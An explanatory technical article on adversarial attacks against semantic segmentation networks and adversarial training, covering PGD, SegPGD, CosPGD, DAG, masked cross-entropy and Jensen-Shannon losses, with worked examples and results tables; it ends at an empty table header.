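# Adversarial training of semantic segmentation networks

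## What does it mean to attack and harden a segmentation network?

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image a class from a fixed list, such as road, car, person or sky. While an image classifier gives one answer for a whole photograph, a segmentation network gives one per pixel, often several hundred thousand, which together form a map of the scene. The map does not separate objects of the same class, so three people standing close together form a single "person" region.

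Networks that segment ordinary images well fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered within a small limit to make the network's output wrong. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on such images and new ones are generated against the current network as training proceeds. The problem was still open in early 2026, when *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) described existing segmentation models as significantly vulnerable and proposed another variant of adversarial training.

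In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe such attacks as a potential threat to self-driving systems and medical image analysis, where safety is critical. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) add a scientific motive, since a network that fails on an invisible change has probably learned flawed features.

### From an image to a map of classes

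A segmentation network takes an image of w by h pixels as w × h × 3 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. It outputs w × h × K numbers, one score for each of the K classes at each pixel. The class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label.

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to get such an output from an ordinary image classifier. A classifier passes the image through layers of small filters that gradually shrink it, and its last layers discard position and return one set of scores. Long and colleagues removed the final classifying layer, converted the other layers that discard position into filters that slide across the image, and added a layer that computes 21 class scores at each point of a coarse grid. The grid had one point for every 32 pixels in each direction, so they enlarged the result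 to full size by interpolation, then used earlier, finer layers to sharpen it.

Later networks keep this division. The backbone, which comes from a classifier, extracts features from the image, and the decoder turns those features into scores for each pixel. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) write in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the backbone commonly starts from the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their decoders start from random weights.

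Four architectures recur in the research on robustness:

- PSPNet, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, pools the backbone's features over the whole image and over grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 regions, and adds this context to the features at each point.
- DeepLabv3, from Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, uses filters with gaps between their elements, at several spacings, to capture objects of different sizes.
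- UPerNet combines features from several depths of the backbone, which in the robustness work is usually a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.
- Segmenter takes a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches, as its backbone and uses a second transformer as its decoder.

### Three datasets

| Dataset | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
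| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 10,582 | 1,449 | 1,456 | 20, plus background |
| Cityscapes | 2,975 | 500 | 1,525 | 19 |
| ADE20K | 20,210 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 150 |

The VOC training figure includes extra annotations that researchers usually add to the original 1,464 images. Researchers generally report robustness results on the validation images.

PASCAL VOC consists of photographs containing objects from 20 classes, with everything else counted as background. Some of the classes look alike, and a baseline network that Zhao and colleagues tested mistook cows for horses and dogs. Background makes up 74% of the validation pixels, according to Halmosi and colleagues, so a network can label most of an image correctly and still miss every object in it. Many of the images contain only a few objects, some large and some small.

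Cityscapes contains street scenes filmed from a moving car. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, counted an average of 7 people and almost 12 vehicles per finely labelled image, with widely varying distances and therefore sizes. They defined 30 classes and dropped the rare ones from the benchmark, which left 19. Annotators could mark unclear regions as void, and the scoring ignores those pixels. The labels are good, since annotators who labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels.

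ADE20K is harder for both networks and annotators. Its benchmark has 150 classes, including pairs such as "field" and "earth" or "mountain" and "hill". *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 19.5 separate objects and regions per image. One expert labelled the whole dataset. Six months later, the same expert relabelled 61 of the images and gave the same label to only 82.4% of the pixels. A score well below 100% on ADE20K is therefore partly due to ambiguity about the right label.

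### Scoring a segmentation

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that receive the right class. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, starts from a score for each class:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of pixels of other classes that it gave this label, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it missed. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. Researchers usually sum the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, but they can also score each image separately and average the results.

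An attack can sharply lower mIoU while barely changing pixel accuracy. Suppose a 10-by-10 image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of a person. The network labels 85 of the road pixels correctly and the other 5 as "person". It labels 6 of the person's pixels correctly and the other 4 as "road". Pixel accuracy is 91%. The IoU is 85 / (85 + 4 + 5), or about 90%, for the road and 6 / (6 + 5 + 4), or 40%, for the person, so the mIoU is about 65%. If an attack then makes the network label the entire image as road, pixel accuracy falls only one point, to 90%, but the IoU for the person drops to zero and the mIoU to 45%.

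The same gap appears on real data without any attack. Zhao and colleagues tested a PSPNet with a 50-layer backbone on ADE20K and measured 80.0% pixel accuracy but only 41.7% mIoU. A few large classes such as wall and floor dominate pixel accuracy, while mIoU weights every class equally, however few pixels it covers.

### The attacker's problem

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as success. Most of the work on segmentation assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can use the network's weights and gradients. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel, but none by more than a radius ε. At ε = 8/255, a common choice, a red value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Success means making as many pixels wrong as possible, whatever wrong class they receive. Croce and colleagues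 write this as

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{a} L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where x is the image, δ the perturbation, a runs over the pixels, f(x+δ)ₐ stands for the network's scores at pixel a, and yₐ is the correct class there. The altered image must also remain a valid image. The loss L is typically cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which grows as the network becomes more wrong.

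Segmentation researchers often leave background pixels out of both training and scoring. Croce and colleagues object that no realistic attacker would alter only the pixels of foreground objects, so they train with background as an additional class and require the network to be robust on all pixels. This gives 21 classes on VOC and 151 on ADE20K.

The standard way to search for a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for image classifiers. Each step applies the update

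$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and L is now the loss averaged over all pixels. With the settings of Gu and colleagues, ε is 8/255 and α is 0.01, about 2.55 units on the 0–255 scale. Take the red value of 120 again. The attack begins by adding random noise within the radius, which might put the value at 126. The attacker runs the network on the noisy image, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how the loss responds to each colour value.

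Suppose the loss rises when this red value rises. Only the sign of the response matters, so the attacker raises the value by one full step, to 128.55. That is outside the permitted range, so clipping brings it back to 128. If the sign had been negative, the value would have gone down to 123.45. Every other colour value moves at the same time, about 671,000 values in all for a crop of 473 by 473 pixels, the size Croce and colleagues use for VOC. The attacker then repeats the procedure on the new image, a hundred times in the version known as PGD100.

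A single perturbation has to change the predictions for some 224,000 pixels in such a crop, and the gradient sums the contributions of all of them, including those already misclassified. This is one reason plain PGD does poorly on segmentation. A good attack still defeats ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues attacked a normally trained UPerNet on VOC at a radius of just 1/255, and their strongest attack cut its pixel accuracy from 93.4% to 4.9% and its mIoU from 77.2% to 0.6%.

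A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust, because the search may have been too weak. Robust accuracy and robust mIoU measured with attacks are therefore upper bounds on the true values.

### Training as a game between two optimizers

Adversarial training places the attacker's problem inside the trainer's. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to find weights θ that solve

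$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization looks for the perturbation that increases the current network's loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under these worst-case perturbations. The formula is the same for segmentation, except that y is a full map of labels and L is an average over pixels. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, and updates the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels. Because each update changes the network slightly, the next batch needs new perturbations.

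This procedure does not obviously reduce the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem from optimization. For smooth functions, it guarantees that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to update the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, since common network layers are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The support is therefore largely empirical. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

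If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image can cause a large loss. But a weak attack can miss the maximum and make the inner problem look solved when it is not. When Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers at larger radii on examples from a single-step attack, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no robustness against PGD.

To check PGD, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence came from small images with one label each, so it may not apply to an attack that must change many thousands of labels at once. Even on small images, the training gave only limited protection. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier trained against seven-step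 PGD correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one.

Stronger inner attacks require more computation. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to obtain the gradient, which is roughly the same work as an ordinary training update. With k attack steps before each update, a batch takes about k + 1 times as much computation as in normal training. With five steps, 50 passes through the dataset take about as much computation as 300 ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that needed more than 100 steps to fool segmentation networks. Training against attacks of that strength would take more than 100 times the computation of normal training. The segmentation networks in this literature have typically been trained against attacks of two to seven steps.

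## Why does the standard attack leave many pixels correct?

To fool an image classifier, an attacker only has to make some wrong class score higher than the right one. To fool a segmentation network across a whole image, the attacker has to meet that condition at every pixel. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that this means more than two million conditions for a full Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. The conditions also interfere with one another, because changing a colour value to get one pixel misclassified also affects the scores of other pixels and may make those harder to misclassify.

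Each attempt also takes a lot of memory and time. For one large network, Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute the gradients for a single Cityscapes image. Attacks that take up to a few seconds per image on a classifier can take tens or hundreds of seconds on a large segmentation network.

They also tested standard PGD. For each image, they searched for the smallest radius at which an attack makes the network misclassify at least 99% of the pixels. Against DeepLabV3+, a successor of DeepLabv3, PGD with cross-entropy and 40 steps per radius failed on at least half of the Cityscapes images, whatever the radius. Their own attack, which treats the misclassification of each pixel as a condition with its own penalty and takes 500 steps, succeeded at a median radius of 0.24/255. PGD therefore failed to find harmful perturbations that existed well within the usual limits.

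The loss causes much of the problem. When Rony and colleagues kept PGD at 40 steps but replaced cross-entropy with a rescaled difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, the median radius fell to 17.75/255, which is still poor but no longer an outright failure.

### How wrong pixels take over the gradient

Let u_{ak} be the network's score for class k at pixel a. Written out by pixel and class, the gradient that PGD follows is:

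$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}} \, \nabla_x u_{ak}$$

The last factor measures how much a score changes with the colour values of the image. The factor before it measures how much the loss changes with that score. This factor acts as a weight, and the larger its magnitude, the more the pixel affects the next step. For cross-entropy, the weight on the true class's score is p_y − 1, where p_y is the network's probability for the true class. The weight on every other class's score is that class's probability.

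Croce and colleagues derive bounds on the combined size of these weights at one pixel:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

The squared size equals (1 − p_y)² plus the squares of the other K − 1 probabilities. These probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the lower bound. No probability exceeds 1, so no square exceeds the probability itself, which gives the upper bound. Both bounds grow as p_y falls, so the most badly wrong pixels carry the most weight.

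Ignoring the sign, the weight on the true-class score is 0.10 for a correct pixel with p_y = 0.9 and 0.99 for a wrong pixel with p_y = 0.01. With the 21 classes of VOC, the bounds put the combined size of the weights between 0.10 and 0.33 for the correct pixel and between 1.01 and 1.40 for the wrong one.

Suppose that half of the 224,000 pixels in a VOC crop are already wrong, all with p_y = 0.01, and the other half are correct with p_y = 0.9. Counting only the true-class scores, the wrong pixels contribute 112,000 × 0.99, or about 111,000 units of weight, and the correct ones contribute 112,000 × 0.1, or about 11,000. About 91% of the weight is therefore on pixels that the attack no longer needs to change.

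Raising a single red value might lower the true-class scores of the correct pixels, as the attacker wants, but raise those of the wrong pixels by the same amount. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, which the wrong pixels dominate, so it lowers the red value. This moves the correct pixels further from flipping, and the attacker only makes some wrong pixels more wrong.

With the same probabilities, the wrong pixels outweigh the correct ones once they make up a little over 9% of the image. When 90% of the pixels are wrong, the remaining correct ones hold about 1% of the weight, so the last correct pixels are the hardest to change. These figures are less exact for real images, because some scores respond to the image much more strongly than others and the bounds do not account for this difference.

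An attack on a classifier does not have this problem. An image that is classified correctly with high confidence also produces a small gradient, but it has only one label, so no other labels' gradients outweigh it, and PGD takes a full step however small the gradient is.

Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. Lowering p_y at a wrong pixel from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the loss without changing the predicted label. Lowering it at a correct pixel from 0.9 to 0.4, with the rest going to one other class, flips the label but adds only 0.8. After flipping a few pixels, PGD can therefore keep raising the total loss without changing any more labels, as Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) argue in *CosPGD*.

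### The effect in measured attacks

Gu and colleagues observed this by splitting the loss between correctly and wrongly classified pixels. They attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on VOC and, at every step, recorded the total loss, the loss from misclassified pixels, and the share of pixels misclassified. They included the share because the loss can rise on pixels that are already misclassified, which makes it a poor measure of the attack's progress.

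Misclassified pixels supplied most of the total loss during the attack. When Gu and colleagues shifted weight towards the correctly classified pixels in the early steps, the misclassified pixels' share of the loss shrank and the attack caused more misclassifications in the same number of steps. This increase is stronger evidence that misclassified pixels steer the attack than their large share of the loss, which does not prove it by itself.

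*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by comparing plain cross-entropy with a masked version that counts only the pixels the network still classifies correctly. Both attacks used 300 steps, one random start and the same automatic choice of step size, so only the loss differed. Croce and colleagues had adversarially trained the robust networks in the table.

| Network and dataset | Radius | Correct without attack | Correct after plain attack | Correct after masked attack |
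|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PSPNet, VOC | 1/255 | 91.9% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC | 4/255 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC | 8/255 | 92.7% | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| Robust UPerNet, VOC | 12/255 | 92.7% | 53.1% | 31.5% |
| Robust Segmenter, ADE20K | 12/255 | 69.1% | 19.8% | 9.8% |

The standard PSPNet has practically no robustness at 1/255, yet the plain attack leaves about one pixel in eight correct even after 300 steps. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, relying on the plain attack would overestimate pixel accuracy by more than 21 points. At 4/255, however, masking does not help.

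### Dense Adversary Generation

Masking is almost as old as attacks on segmentation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, built it into an algorithm called Dense Adversary Generation, or DAG. It starts by giving every pixel a wrong target class. A random reshuffling of the classes, drawn anew for each image, supplies the targets, so that all "dog" pixels might get the target "train". Each step then goes as follows:

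1. Run the network and find the active set, which consists of the pixels that still have their correct label.
2. For the active pixels only, compute the gradient that raises the target class's score and lowers the true class's score, and add these gradients up.
3. Rescale the sum so that the largest change to any colour value is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and add it to the image.

DAG stops when the active set is empty or after 200 steps. A pixel drops out of the sum as soon as it has any wrong label, even if that label isn't the target. DAG also uses raw scores instead of cross-entropy, which fixes the weights at 1 for the target class and −1 for the true class. An active pixel whose true class has probability 0.9 therefore counts as much as one whose true class has probability 0.5.

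Xie and colleagues tested DAG on 736 VOC images with fully convolutional networks, which Long and colleagues had introduced. The attack lowered the stronger network's mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1% and a weaker one's from 48.0% to 4.0%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the stronger network's mIoU stayed at 65.5%, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

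The attack by Xie and colleagues took 54 steps on average for the stronger network and 32 for the weaker one, and fewer than 1% of the images were unfinished after 200 steps. Gu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that fooling a segmentation network takes more than 100 steps, but its averages for segmentation are well below that. The task was also easier than it looks, because the attack did not target background pixels, which cover most of a typical VOC image.

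DAG has no fixed radius and keeps adding steps until enough pixels are wrong. Rony and colleagues describe it as a form of greedy algorithm that does nothing to keep the perturbation small. In their test on Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, DAG needed a median radius of 6.30/255 to make 99% of the pixels wrong. That is far better than PGD with cross-entropy, but about 26 times the radius their own attack needed.

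### Ignored pixels can turn correct again

When an attack works only on the pixels that are still correct, each step also changes the scores of the ignored ones, and nothing in the loss keeps those wrong. Suppose a pixel has just flipped, with 48% for the true class and 52% for another. The next step ignores it and happens to raise the true class to 53%, so the pixel is correct again. DAG reselects the correct pixels at every step, so this pixel returns to the loss and may flip again. But flipping the same pixel twice takes extra steps, and if the attack ends before the second flip, the pixel counts as correct.

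Gu and colleagues say this is why setting the weight of misclassified pixels to zero does not work well. They also ran a version of DAG inside PGD against two adversarially trained networks on VOC, and it was weaker than their own attack with the same amount of computation. Croce and colleagues add that a mask makes the loss discontinuous, because a pixel's contribution drops to zero when it becomes misclassified, and they warn of oscillations.

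In *RP-PGD*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on a PSPNet on VOC. Fewer than 1% of the pixels that the network had mislabelled before the attack became correct. This does not refute the objection to masking, which concerns pixels that the attack itself has flipped. Many of those lie close to the boundary between two classes. The test also used plain cross-entropy, which keeps pushing wrong pixels further from the truth, so it could not show what happens to pixels that an attack ignores.

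Zhang and colleagues treat the two groups separately for this reason. To measure how much each group matters, they ran 100-step attacks on a standard PSPNet and on one trained against three-step PGD, varying which pixels the loss covered. The table gives the mIoU on VOC after each attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Pixels in the loss | Standard PSPNet | Adversarially trained PSPNet |
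|---|---|---|
| Only pixels that have never been wrong | 2.65% | 13.37% |
| These and pixels flipped during the attack | 0.65% | 10.06% |
| These and pixels wrong before the attack | 2.97% | 12.84% |
| All pixels, with different weights | 0.61% | 9.83% |

Adding the flipped pixels clearly strengthens the attack on both networks, while adding the natural mistakes makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues call the first row similar to DAG, but its rule is stricter because it permanently excludes a pixel once it has flipped. DAG would attack that pixel again if it became correct. The table therefore probably overstates how much DAG's kind of masking weakens the attack.

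How much reverting matters may depend on how robust the network is at the chosen radius. Croce and colleagues conjecture that where robustness is low, an attack pushes wrong pixels so far past the boundary that they rarely return, so masking helps by concentrating the attack on the rest. Where robustness is high, most pixels are either still correct or only just wrong, and an attack has to balance all of them. This fits the results for the robust UPerNet, where masking gained more than 21 points at 12/255 and nothing at 4/255. The small number of wrong pixels at 4/255 may also contribute. Only about 11% are wrong even at the end of the attack, so they take less weight away from the others. Several later attacks use losses that gradually reduce the weight of wrong pixels instead of either keeping it in full or removing it.

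Masked cross-entropy also weights the correct pixels unevenly, favouring those closest to flipping. A pixel with a probability of 0.6 for the true class has a weight of 0.4 on that class's score, 400 times the weight of 0.001 for a pixel with a probability of 0.999. At a probability of exactly 1, both of Croce and colleagues' bounds are zero and the pixel has no influence. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that attacking only the correct pixels with a confidence of 1 has minimal effect. They also point out that a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it, so correct neighbours can cause a flipped pixel to revert to its true class. Reweighting the loss does not remove this difficulty by itself.

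## How do segmentation-specific attacks weight the pixels?

Most attacks designed for segmentation keep the steps of PGD and change how much each pixel contributes to them. SegPGD, CosPGD, masked cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon attack all fit one formula. Each gives pixel a a multiplier m_a and follows the sum

$$\sum_a m_a \, \nabla_x L_{CE}(u_a, y_a)$$

where L_CE is the cross-entropy at that pixel. Plain PGD sets every multiplier to 1. Doubling all the multipliers changes nothing, because PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so what matters is the ratio between one pixel's multiplier and another's.

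### Weights that depend on right or wrong

Gu and colleagues split the pixels into those the network currently labels correctly, P^T, and those it labels wrongly, P^F. SegPGD then uses the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\Big[\big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\sum_{a \in P^T} L_{CE}(u_a, y_a) + \lambda(t)\sum_{a \in P^F} L_{CE}(u_a, y_a)\Big], \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

Here H and W are the height and width of the image, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At each step the attacker runs the network, sorts the pixels into the two groups, computes the weighted loss, and then moves and clips the image as in PGD. The sorting uses predictions the attacker already has, so a step takes about as much computation as a PGD step.

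In a ten-step SegPGD attack, λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 each step, reaching 0.45 at the last. The attack starts on the correct pixels alone and ends with weights of 0.55 for correct pixels and 0.45 for wrong ones. This schedule is meant to flip as many pixels as possible early on and later keep them from reverting. If λ reached 0.5, both groups would have the same weight and SegPGD would be identical to PGD.

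How much the schedule helps depends on how low p_y is at the wrong pixels. In the earlier example, half the image's pixels are correct at p_y = 0.9 and half are wrong at p_y = 0.01, and the wrong half holds 91% of the weight under plain cross-entropy. Over ten steps of SegPGD, the wrong half's share is zero at the first step, 34% at the second, 52% at the third and 89% at the last. A real attack starts with far fewer wrong pixels, so the early steps matter more than this fixed mixture suggests. But SegPGD does little to reduce the weight of very wrong pixels near the end of the attack, when they are most numerous.

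Gu and colleagues compared the rising linear schedule with constant values of λ, including 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and with plain PGD. The rising schedule lowered mIoU the most, and they attribute the weaker results of low constant weights to reverting pixels. Logarithmic and exponential schedules were about as effective as the linear one. This is a weak test of the schedule's shape, since all three curves rise from 0 towards 0.5 and stay close together. At the sixth of ten steps, λ is 0.25 on the linear schedule, 0.29 on the logarithmic one and 0.21 on the exponential one.

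SegPGD's advantage over PGD varies with the network. On a PSPNet trained on VOC against three-step PGD, 100 steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 13.9%, while 100 steps of SegPGD reduced it to 9.7%. On a PSPNet trained against seven-step PGD, the same attacks reduced mIoU to 17.0% and 16.2%.

The same weighting works in a single-step attack. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, moves every colour value once by the full radius. SegFGSM adds SegPGD's weights to it. Its only step is the first one, so λ is 0 and the loss covers only the correctly classified pixels. (Gu and colleagues give λ = 1 here, which contradicts their schedule and their description.) Reverting is less of a problem because no later step can undo a flip. SegFGSM lowered mIoU by 5 to 6 points more than FGSM on four normally trained networks, and by about 1 to 3 points more on four adversarially trained ones.

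### The argument that SegPGD converges faster

Gu and colleagues also offer what they call a convergence analysis, which measures progress by the share of misclassified pixels. SegPGD's first step uses only the correctly classified pixels. Pixels the network already misclassifies mostly stay wrong under small changes, so SegPGD loses little by leaving them out, while in PGD they affect the direction of the step. SegPGD should therefore flip more pixels to a wrong class. At later steps both attacks use all pixels, but SegPGD gives the correct ones more weight, and Gu and colleagues conclude that it stays ahead of PGD.

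This argument is informal. It gives no bound on the number of misclassified pixels after a given number of steps, and no conditions under which SegPGD must beat PGD. Gu and colleagues state the premise about natural mistakes as a general rule and do not measure it. Even if it holds, the claim about the first step can fail on a particular image. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but each step moves the colour values by about 2.55 units. A step can also raise the summed loss of the correct pixels by making the network less certain about many of them without changing any of their predicted classes.

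The claim about later steps is harder to defend. Pixels move between the groups, so the attack maximizes a different function at each step, and the wrong pixels now include recently flipped ones that could easily revert. Gu and colleagues state the optimization problem as maximizing the total cross-entropy, which is exactly what plain PGD does, but they judge convergence by the number of wrong pixels. The case for SegPGD therefore rests on their measurements.

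### Dropping wrong pixels altogether

Masked cross-entropy keeps λ at 0 for the whole attack. Croce and colleagues define it as

$$L_{MCE}(u, y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big] \cdot L_{CE}(u, y)$$

where the indicator is 1 for a correct pixel and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike DAG, which also drops wrong pixels, this attack has a fixed radius, needs no target classes, and uses cross-entropy instead of raw scores. A second version divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training images, in order to lower mIoU.

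The mask causes a problem for APGD, the version of PGD that Croce and colleagues use, because APGD sets its step size according to whether the loss rises. Suppose a pixel's probability for the true class falls from 0.51 to 0.48 and its label flips. The pixel contributed 0.67 to the masked loss before the flip and contributes nothing afterwards. The loss has fallen even though the attack has succeeded at this pixel, and APGD would treat that fall as a lack of progress. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

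Croce and colleagues found that, of five single attacks, masked cross-entropy lowered pixel accuracy the most in 11 of 18 combinations of network and radius. This seems to contradict Gu and colleagues, who found that setting λ to 0 works poorly. But the set-ups differ in more than the mask. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step size, at most 100 steps and mIoU as the measure, while Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the masked loss for 300 steps. With more steps and a better choice of step size, an attack has more chances to flip a pixel again after it reverts to the correct class.

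### Weights that follow the prediction

In both SegPGD and masked cross-entropy, a pixel's weight changes abruptly when its prediction crosses the decision boundary. At the second of ten steps, SegPGD multiplies a correct pixel's loss by 0.95 and a wrong pixel's by 0.05, whether the wrong pixel has only just flipped or the network assigns the wrong class a probability near 1. Agnihotri and colleagues criticize this abrupt change. Their attack, CosPGD, presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead uses a weight that changes gradually with the prediction.

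The weight is the cosine similarity between the network's output at a pixel and the correct label. The label is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so the cosine reduces to

$$m = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}$$

where p is the vector of class probabilities and p_y the probability of the true class. A correct pixel with 90% for the true class and 10% for one other class has a multiplier of 0.99. If the split is 48% to 52% against the true class, the multiplier is 0.68, and if it is 1% to 99%, the multiplier is 0.01. The pixel that has only just flipped thus keeps most of its weight, and the very wrong one loses nearly all of it.

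Because the weight measures similarity, it does not need the discrete labels that a rule like SegPGD's uses to sort pixels into right and wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues can therefore apply the attack to other tasks with an output for every pixel, such as optical flow, which estimates how each point in a scene moves between two frames.

CosPGD's pixel weights depend on how the attacker converts scores into numbers between 0 and 1. The formula above uses softmax, which compares the scores of all classes and returns probabilities that add up to 1. Another version uses the sigmoid, which converts each score separately. Suppose a very wrong pixel has a score of 6 for the true class, 10.6 for one rival and strongly negative scores for the rest. Softmax gives the true class about 1%, but the sigmoid gives both leading classes nearly 1, so the multiplier is 0.71. A correct pixel with scores of 10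 for the true class and 7.8 for its rival gets the same multiplier, so the sigmoid version fails to distinguish the wrong pixel from the correct one, as the weighting should.

Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD much stronger with a softmax than with a sigmoid. Croce and colleagues describe it with a sigmoid and had to write their own implementation, so their comparisons may understate the attack's strength.

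### The Jensen-Shannon loss

Croce and colleagues reach a similar weighting by replacing the loss itself. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are by comparing each with their average. For the predicted distribution p and a label e_y that puts all its probability on the true class, the definition is

$$L_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{KL}\Big(p \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{p+e_y}{2}\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{KL}\Big(e_y \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{p+e_y}{2}\Big)$$

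where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. For every class except the true one, the average is half the predicted probability, so the ratio is always 2. The terms for these classes add up to (1 − p_y) log 2, however the network divides the probability among them. After simplification, the loss depends only on p_y:

$$L_{JS} = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p_y \log p_y - (1+p_y)\log(1+p_y)\,\big]$$

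It is 0 when p_y is 1 and approaches log 2, about 0.69, as p_y goes to 0. A single pixel therefore adds at most log 2, whereas its cross-entropy can grow without limit.

A bounded loss does not by itself settle how strongly a pixel pulls on the next step. That depends on the gradient with respect to the scores, which is a product of two factors. The first is the response of the loss to p_y:

$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial p_y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}$$

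This factor becomes infinitely large in magnitude as p_y approaches 0. The second factor, the response of p_y to the score of class k, comes from softmax and equals p_y(δ_yk − p_k), where δ_yk is 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. The product is

$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial u_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \log\Big(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\Big)\,(\delta_{yk} - p_k)$$

As p_y approaches 0, the logarithm grows much more slowly than p_y shrinks, so their product goes to 0 for every class. Cross-entropy has the same softmax factor, but its derivative with respect to p_y is −1/p_y, which cancels the p_y, so the gradient does not shrink.

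The gradient of cross-entropy is p_k − δ_yk, so the Jensen-Shannon gradient at a pixel has the same direction and differs only by the multiplier

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_y \log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

For the correct pixel with p_y = 0.9, the weight on the true-class score falls from 0.10 under cross-entropy to about 0.034. For the very wrong pixel with p_y = 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.023. In the image split evenly between these two kinds of pixel, the wrong pixels get 40% of the total weight instead of 91%.

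The reduction is gentler than in CosPGD, where the wrong half of the pixels would hold about 9%. At p_y = 0.01, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is still two-thirds of the correct pixel's. It becomes negligible only at much lower probabilities, such as p_y = 0.0001, where it is about 0.0005. Pixels with a true-class probability of about 0.32 get the largest weight, 0.154. With two competing classes, such a pixel is already misclassified but could still become correct again. As with cross-entropy, the weight also vanishes as p_y approaches 1, so pixels that the network labels correctly with near certainty remain hard to attack.

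### Which loss suits which radius?

If Croce and colleagues' conjecture about reverting pixels is right, the Jensen-Shannon loss should give the stronger attack at small radii, because it keeps pushing pixels that have only just flipped, and masked cross-entropy should give the stronger attack at large radii. The table shows pixel accuracy after each attack on six networks that Croce and colleagues adversarially trained. Each cell lists masked cross-entropy first and Jensen-Shannon second, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

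| Network and dataset | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
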